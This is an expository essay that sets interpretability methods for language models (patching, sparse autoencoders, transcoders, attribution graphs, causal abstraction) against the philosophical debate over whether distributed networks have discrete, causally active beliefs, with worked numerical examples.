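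An experimenter can patch a single connection in a transformer by subtracting the sending component's contribution from the residual stream that one receiving component reads and adding a stored contribution in its place. There are many more connections to test than components. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 144 attention heads but tens of thousands of connections. Patching a single connection also affects every longer route that passes through it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, Isolating Path Effects, that changes one complete route from input to output without changing the others.

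The measured effect can be a feature's activation instead of the model's output. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps Pythia 70M, a small language model, continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show how the model computes this feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the effect and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of lists of numbers, to detectors of increasing sequences.

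### The advantage over brains

The best argument for these tests is that experimenters have complete access to the network. They know every weight and activation, can set any of them to any value, and can repeat the run with everything else exactly the same. Neuroscientists, by contrast, record from a small fraction of a brain's cells, their interventions affect neighbouring tissue, and they cannot return the brain to an earlier state.

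Hidden common causes can undermine causal claims about people or economies, but Mueller points out that a neural network is a complete causal graph, meaning it contains everything that determines how an input becomes an output. So if the output changes after a patch, the patch caused the change.

This is a good reply to part of the 1990 argument. Replacing a given activation has a definite effect, however widely the network distributes its information. The experimenter does not have to find a discrete part either, and can patch a whole layer if necessary. The reply is less convincing for stored beliefs. An experimenter can find one input on which a model represents a singular noun and another on which it represents a plural one. But Network A has stored "Dogs have fur" in its weights whatever its input, so no second input can supply the activations of a network without that belief. The experimenter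 would have to change the weights, either by training the network again without the sentence or by editing the existing weights. These methods would probably produce different networks, and the output "without the belief" might depend on which method was used. Counterfactual tests therefore work best for what a model represents about its current input.

### How well the methods find a known mechanism

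A method can give an exact answer about one activation and still miss part of the mechanism behind a skill. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare how well methods find these mechanisms. Its main tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

Because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, Mueller and colleagues built one test around a network they trained to complete the Mary and John sentences using a circuit chosen in advance. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. Its score is the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

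For four ordinary models, they measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they patch everything outside it. With *m* as the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues computed *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and took the average distance from 1. The table gives some results for the Mary and John task.

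| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

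Attribution patching, a fast estimate of exact patching, came much closer to the known circuit than exact patching did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several change together. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, but exact patching scored 0.28, which means it mostly ranked true connections below false ones. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, this result comes from one circuit in one specially trained network.

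Exact patching does better when the units are whole attention heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 15 combinations of model and task, partly by measuring how much performance a model lost when its top-ranked heads were patched. Exact patching scored 0.64 on average, against 0.56 for attribution patching and 0.65 for the paper's own method with one setting per model. This measure favours exact patching, which ranks heads by the damage done when each is patched alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, exact patching took 97 minutes and the paper's method took about 15.

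Scores on the ordinary models have risen since 2025, but they are hard to interpret. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the MIB leaderboard with a learned ranking that scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This score is the average of *f* itself, not its distance from 1, so a circuit can also score higher by preferring the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, the average distance from 1 was about 0.92 for these circuits and 0.24 for the rival method. Arora and colleagues found the components that push the model towards the right answer, which is useful, but their circuits do not behave like the model. The published results give no score on the known circuit for any team in the 2025 shared task, so the newer methods' gains are little evidence that they would recover a true mechanism more often.

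*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that MIB's circuits consist of large components, such as attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, so a correct circuit may still not show which feature inside a component mattered. MIB also doesn't cover explaining what the components do, a task for which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether such explanations have an objective ground truth.

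A second part of MIB comes closer to testing which representation caused an answer. A method has to find where a model encodes a quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The experimenter replaces that part of the activation with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method has found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The best method searches for directions in the activations where such replacements produce the predicted answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions for the carried 1 were right 54% of the time on average across layers, and 65% in the best layer. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, no method did better than chance. Results were much better for multiple-choice questions about colours, where predictions about the position of the right option in Llama were correct 77% of the time on average and 91% in the best layer.

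In the shared task, one team raised the average for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 84% by allowing more flexible transformations of the activations. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible transformation can produce a feature that the model does not have. The failure to find a variable for the carried 1 is also ambiguous. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a form that the methods cannot detect.

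## The view that discrete features can be found

Researchers may have failed to find a variable for the carried 1 only because they described the model's activations in the wrong terms. The third position relies on this possibility. A network that looks thoroughly mixed when examined unit by unit may still divide into separate, meaningful and causally active parts when described differently. If it does, researchers can ask whether each part helped produce a given answer.

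### The exchange of 1994

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel point out that the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel present a network as a counterexample. One good counterexample would be enough, because the assumption is supposed to hold for distributed networks in general. They conclude that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limitations.

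Ramsey replied that their network had some causally discrete parts and some distributed parts, but none that were truly both. He was more inclined to accept their criticism of the argument from generalisation, and he revised that argument.

His reply sets a useful standard for answering the 1990 argument. A critic has to find something that is spread over shared units but can still be separated from everything else those units encode.

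### Three features in two units

In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give this as a likely reason single units in language models respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts.

Suppose a network has to keep track of rain, snow and the weekend, as the coat network did, but has only two hidden units, which can take negative values. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

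$$d_{\text{rain}}=(1,\,0),\qquad d_{\text{snow}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_{\text{weekend}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation pattern is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs 0.

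| Features present | Two hidden units | Rain reader | Snow reader | Weekend reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weekend | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain and snow | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network represents both snow and the weekend with the same two units. On a dry weekend, both units are active and send signals to the snow reader, but the signals add up to −0.5, so the reader outputs 0. The network's representation of snow therefore plays no part in the later computation, even though the units it uses are active.

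The direction for snow meets Ramsey's standard fairly well, though he could object that each reader has its own weights, so the discrete part of this network isn't distributed. The direction extends across both units, and subtracting it from the pattern for rain and snow leaves exactly the pattern for rain.

However, the separation is imperfect. When rain and snow are both present, each registers at half strength, and when all three features are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time. A large model has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than in this example.

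### Learning a dictionary of features

Nobody knows the directions in a real model beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder takes an activation pattern *x* and computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the pattern from those strengths:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d .$$

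Each column of the matrix *W*_d is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training keeps these columns at a fixed length and minimises

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt pattern. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which favours explanations that use few of them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

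The penalty can determine which features the autoencoder finds. In the example with two units, the three directions add up to zero, so rain at strength 1 gives exactly the same pattern as rain at strength 2 with snow and the weekend at strength 1 each. The total strength is 1 in the first explanation and 4 in the second. The penalty is therefore lower for rain alone, which is the right answer only if features really are sparse.

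A feature found in this way may also merely correlate with a concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. They note that, on some theories of concepts, the feature would also need to play a causal role in what the model says about the bridge. Researchers tested for this causal role by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model then claimed to be the bridge.

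Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output. The experiment is good evidence that later layers use this direction as a representation of the bridge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, where the feature is never nearly that strong.

### From states to steps

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but doesn't explain how the network gets from one state to the next. Researchers developed a variant, the *transcoder*, to explain that change. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that a transcoder learns to reproduce a component's output from its input, while an autoencoder learns to rebuild the input.

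Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of a model's multilayer perceptrons together. Let *x*^ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The strengths *a*^ℓ of that layer's features, and the estimate *ŷ*^ℓ of its perceptron's output, are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

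JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0 and leaves larger values unchanged. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. As with the autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active per token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

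### Tracing one answer

Replacing a model's perceptrons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model on varied text, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

This isn't good enough to explain individual answers, so they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. They hold these values fixed and add an error term at each layer and position to correct the transcoder's errors.

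The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it even with a useless dictionary. It also holds only for the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

Holding these values fixed makes it simple to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. If *s* is an earlier feature and *t* a later one, the contribution is

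$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t .$$

Here *a*ₛ is the strength of *s*, *d*ₛ^ℓ is the direction it adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and *e*ₜ is the direction that *t* reads. The matrix *J*_ℓ combines all the routes from *d*ₛ^ℓ to *e*ₜ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The weight *w* is therefore the amount that each unit of *s* adds to the input of *t*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images. It uses the same rule with a simpler transcoder for each layer.

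Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.7, the total input is 2.5. This is above the "Austin" feature's threshold of 1, so the feature becomes active at strength 2.5.

An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between nodes. The nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the less influential parts. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

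Such a graph gives "operative" a fairly precise meaning. A feature is operative in an output if it is active and a chain of edges connects it to that output. The strength of the chain shows how much the feature contributes. Clark's test depends instead on what would have happened without the feature. Ameisen and colleagues note that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, because several mechanisms often work in parallel.

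### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains a path on which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

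Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in the original model by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on features that promote naming a capital. The model answered with other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital, but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
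- Inhibiting the features that promote naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals.

Next, they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone, because damaging the model could easily produce a wrong answer but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated.

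The effect of changing a feature can also depend on where in the text it is changed. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit", were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they did so at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

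In these experiments, researchers fix the perceptron outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance. The direct effects of one feature on another before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically, and only the later effects and the model's output test it. Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically choose the layer where the intervention has the greatest effect, and that setting features to 0 often isn't enough to change the answer. A successful test with negative values therefore shows that the features can control the answer, but not that the answer depended on their normal activity.

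### What the dictionary misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. One cause of failure is reconstruction error. The error terms in a graph affect later nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one test, the model refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what had activated the refusal-related features.

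They measure this problem by calculating the share of influence on an output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. In one published graph, the share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate transcoders for each layer.

Another failure is that the graphs show what information attention moves between positions, but not why. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature on the tokens after "(b)", but did not explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a July 2025 method that adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

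A feature can also matter by being inactive. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. If the model makes up a fact about someone, part of the reason may be that these features were inactive. The graphs show only active features by default, so Ameisen and colleagues found the inactive ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

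### Features that depend on the dictionary

A larger dictionary often divides the features found by a smaller one. If features are the network's real parts, it should instead add features that the smaller one missed. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promoted "during" did so on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one and leaves, for example, a feature for all American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

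Training the same dictionary twice may not produce the same features, because training starts from random values and the loss may have several good solutions. Among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, Ameisen and colleagues mention a "lack of canonicalization", meaning that no single set of features is standard.

Researchers deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand, as with "Texas" in the Dallas graph. This weakens the claim that the method discovers discrete parts, because people decide where some of the boundaries are. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. A group can also have a predictable effect even if there is more than one reasonable way to divide it. Whether the model has one Texas feature or six may not matter for determining whether Texas affected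 the output.

The type of dictionary can change the causal explanation more seriously. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. It also hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that process, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

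### How closely the replacement follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn, compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same interventions in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers, and errors in the size of the changes were worse for larger dictionaries.

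Graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones. Ameisen and colleagues say that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not guarantee that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model. The transcoder and the model could still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The earlier figure, which Barez and colleagues still cite in their November 2026 survey, was 50% for the 18-layer model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one comes from the 2026 study's own task prompts, while the earlier test left out words that the model found easy. Researchers should check the match on the kind of prompt they want to explain.

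In image recognition, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a model performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but performance fell when they replaced every layer across the whole image. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in an image generator. Each of its graphs explains only one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one position and one generation step, rather than a whole image.

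*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether transcoders are needed. In six published transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it found that many features closely resemble single neurons, the perceptrons' hidden units. It also measured how well the transcoders and the neurons predict the effect of small changes in a layer's input. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The neuron-like features accounted for essentially all of the transcoders' success, and the other features scored around 0.1 in most layers.

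This result doesn't show that the neurons have clear meanings. In the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder were much easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a description that people can understand and one that follows the model's computation more closely. The third position requires one description with both properties.

### Is this the hidden code?

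Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code would undermine their argument. They meant a code like the one in their word-processor example, where someone could erase one sentence and leave the others intact.

The features in the Dallas example don't quite meet this standard. Some represent Dallas and others represent Texas, but none represents the proposition that Dallas is in Texas, which appears in the graph as a connection between the two groups. Inhibiting the Dallas features presumably disrupts many of the model's outputs about the city, not just those that depend on this proposition. To remove only the proposition, an experimenter would have to remove the connection alone, and in the original model that connection combines many routes through shared weights.

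When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. The second path includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. Each of these features resembles an entry in an addition table. It remains in the transcoder's weights when inactive but affects the answer only in certain sums.

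Inhibiting these features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, while inhibiting the features for the final 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95. Ameisen and colleagues note that 98 is what the model would get if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the code is only partly understood even in this example. The researchers had also mislabelled some addition features when they relied only on examples of text.

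Researchers have found part of a hidden code, mainly for concepts and simple rules. This is enough to reject the view that asking about one representation is always meaningless when representations share units. If replacing Texas features with California features changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", it makes sense to ask whether the model represented Texas on the way to its original answer. The 1990 thesis could still be true of networks that have no discrete features, perhaps including Networks A and B, and of some computations inside a language model. When a graph consists mostly of error terms, the dictionary may have missed the relevant features, or there may be no discrete features to find.

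## The view that causes can be real at a higher level

According to the fourth position, a belief can cause an action, and a variable in a computation can cause an output, without having a unit or dictionary feature of its own. In much the same way, high pressure can burst a balloon, although no single molecule of the gas has a pressure. Philosophers defended this position in the 1990s in reply to Ramsey and colleagues. AI researchers have since given it a mathematical form that they can test on real networks.

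### Egan and the sickle-cell gene

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan accepts that many networks have no discrete part that represents a given proposition, but denies that it follows, as the 1990 argument claims, that the proposition's representation plays no causal role. That inference also assumes that only a discrete part can be a cause, which Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for. They would have to show that distributed representations are by-products that have no effect on the computation, and the researchers who build distributed networks do not treat them that way.

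She then supposes that the conclusion is true in the sense that the laws of the network theory do not refer to the complicated states that represent propositions. Even then, she thinks, beliefs could cause behaviour, because theories at different levels can divide things up differently. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and the gene has a distinct role in genetics. A biochemist might find that the chemical structure behind it forms no natural unit, but this would not show that the gene has no effects.

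The gene is a poor example because this discrete cause in genetics has a discrete chemical basis. Egan wrote in 1995 that the gene had no biochemical characterisation, but biochemists had known since the 1950s that the disease comes from a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin. The gene differs from the usual version by a single letter of DNA. Her general point still holds, since she could have used the pressure of a gas as her example instead.

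Egan's reply removes a bad inference, but it does not explain how to tell which of two beliefs a person acted on. On her view, it can be true that Alice went to the office for the e-mail and not to see her assistant. Egan suggests that the current activation pattern of the hidden units may explain the beliefs at work on a given occasion, while the connection strengths and learning history explain the rest. But Network A uses the same four hidden units for every sentence, so someone would still have to identify what in the pattern corresponds to a particular belief.

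### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Another way to place beliefs at a higher level is to deny that they are inner states, and van Gelder describes two versions of this view. For the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, to believe something is to tend to act in a wide variety of ways that fit together. For his student Daniel Dennett, beliefs are abstract states that an observer attributes to a whole system to predict what it will do. Complex inner mechanisms produce the behaviour, but van Gelder warns against confusing those mechanisms with the beliefs.

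Van Gelder compares the mind to an economy, which includes factories, products, rules and exchanges. Studying only inner processing leaves out part of the mind, just as studying only factories leaves out part of the economy. He therefore accepts that the mind is not simply the brain at work and that cognitive science covers only part of it.

This view has a further problem, which matters more for causal attribution. Alice's behaviour over the years fits both of her wishes, so by this standard she has both. But the pattern does not show which wish made her go to the office on this occasion, and if wishes are not inner causes, nothing inside her could settle it. Clark's counterfactual test would not help a defender of the view, because it fails in cases like Alice's.

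Egan rejects this view for two reasons. First, when people say that a woman gave up smoking because she thought it was harming her health, they seem to use "because" in the same way as when they say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Second, Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person, but only because Martian scientists operate it by remote control. Its behaviour fits the pattern of someone with beliefs, yet Egan thinks it has none because its own inner states do not cause what it does.

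### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is an exact version of the idea that an inner cause need not be a discrete part. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, known as the high-level model, and a map τ that translates states of the network into values of those variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, require that

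$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input *x* and every intervention *I* ← *i*, which sets some internal values *I* of the network *N* to *i*. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm *A*.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One hypothesis is that the network adds *a* and *b* to get a subtotal *S*, stores *c* separately, and then adds *S* and *c*. On the input 1, 3, 5, *S* is 4 and the answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, *S* is 9 and the answer is 15. If someone runs the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 but replaces *S* with 9, its value from the second input, the answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

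To test whether the hidden unit *L*₃ holds *S*, a researcher can run the network on 1, 3, 5, copy in the activation that *L*₃ had on 4, 5, 6, and check whether the output is 14. This interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact result.

The Stanford example doesn't specify the weights. The two networks below would both add perfectly. In each, the output is *L*₁ + *L*₃, and *L*₂ has no effect on it because its outgoing weight is 0.

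| | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | *L*₃ | Activations on 1, 3, 5 | *L*₃ on 4, 5, 6 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder 1 | *c* | *b* | *a* + *b* | 5, 3, 4 | 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Adder 2 | *b* + *c* | *b* | *a* | 8, 3, 1 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The swap confirms the hypothesis for Adder 1 and refutes it for Adder 2. Both adders get every sum right, so comparing their answers could not have distinguished them.

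A single successful swap is not enough to confirm a hypothesis. If the researcher copies *L*₃ in Adder 2 from a run on 4, 3, 6, the output is again 12, but this time the algorithm also predicts 12. The wrong hypothesis passes because the second number is the same in both inputs. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

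A variable that passes can reasonably be called a representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria: an internal state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In Adder 1, *L*₃ meets all three. After the swap, it holds 9 although the first two numbers add up to 4, and the answer is also off by 5.

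*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of units. But this brings back the discrete parts that the fourth position was meant to avoid.

### Learning the map

Adder 3 has no such groups. With *S* = *a* + *b* as before, its two working units mix the subtotal with the third number:

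$$L_1=0.6\,S-0.8\,c,\qquad L_3=0.8\,S+0.6\,c,\qquad y=-0.2\,L_1+1.4\,L_3 .$$

On the inputs 1, 3, 5, the activations of *L*₁ and *L*₃ are −1.6 and 6.2, and on 4, 5, 6 they are 0.6 and 10.8. The outputs are 9 and 15, both correct. Copying *L*₁ from the second run into the first gives an output of 8.56, and copying *L*₃ gives 15.44, so neither unit alone holds *S*. *S* is the distance along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To raise it from 4 to 9 in the first run, the researcher adds five times that direction, which is (3, 4). The activations become 1.4 and 10.2, and the output is 14.

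Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. A researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The method then rotates the activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotates back, and lets the network finish. If *h* is the activation pattern on the original input and *h*′ the pattern on the other input, the new pattern is

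$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h+P_S\,R\,h'\big),$$

where *R* is the rotation, *P*_S keeps only the coordinates assigned to *S*, and *P*₀ keeps only the others. The method compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts *R* to reduce the error. The network's own weights never change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a small network to do this perfectly, then tested whether it first judged if each pair matched and then compared the two judgements. A search through groups of neurons in the first layer reached an accuracy of only 0.60, where chance is about 0.5. The learned rotation reached 1.00 on the pairs of inputs used to find it. The rotation could not fit every algorithm,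 since one that stored the first object's identity scored at most 0.55 in any layer.

A perfect score doesn't prove that a network has formed an abstract relation. In BERT, an older language model, researchers found a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and the results of swapping it matched the algorithm every time. But within the same dimensions, they also found separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT may only have stored both words there and compared them later. In the network that compares pairs, they found no such separate representation of the first object, so that network seems to have formed the abstract relation.

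Researchers have since used the method on much larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs to the language model Alpaca, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied arithmetic in Llama. This is the same method that had only limited success with the carried 1.

### Maps that can fit anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit on the map, the test is empty. Any network then matches any algorithm for the same task, if five assumptions hold:

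- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- For each layer and each possible output, there is some activation pattern that would produce that output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces its own activation pattern, the pattern identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then look up the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have on that input. After a swap, it can look up an activation pattern that makes the network give the predicted answer. Because the map supplies both the values and the pattern, the network passes the test whether or not it uses the variables.

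The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear network that can be run backwards. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had worked much worse in the deeper layers, which suggested that the judgements about each pair were easiest to find in the early layers. With the flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It was above 80% even in a network with random weights.

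The algorithm for the Mary and John sentences had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. A model with random weights has not learned to identify the recipient, so a perfect score under such a map is not evidence that a model has learned to do so.

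Geiger and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when they found that even rotations could raise the score above chance in a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

Philosophers had worried about a similar problem since the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger form of this argument, because it holds even when interventions have to match. The theorem is also a problem for Egan, who says that common sense doesn't specify how beliefs are realised. If any structure can realise a belief, it is too easy to find one.

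### Limits on the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, and the evidence partly supports this. As the Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, so the map seemed to track something the model had learned. But allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store features as directions. Without this assumption, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity with no agreed way to do so, which is the dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper.

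The assumption that causal variables are encoded linearly can fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a pattern stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. In 2025, they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues thought there was already strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly.

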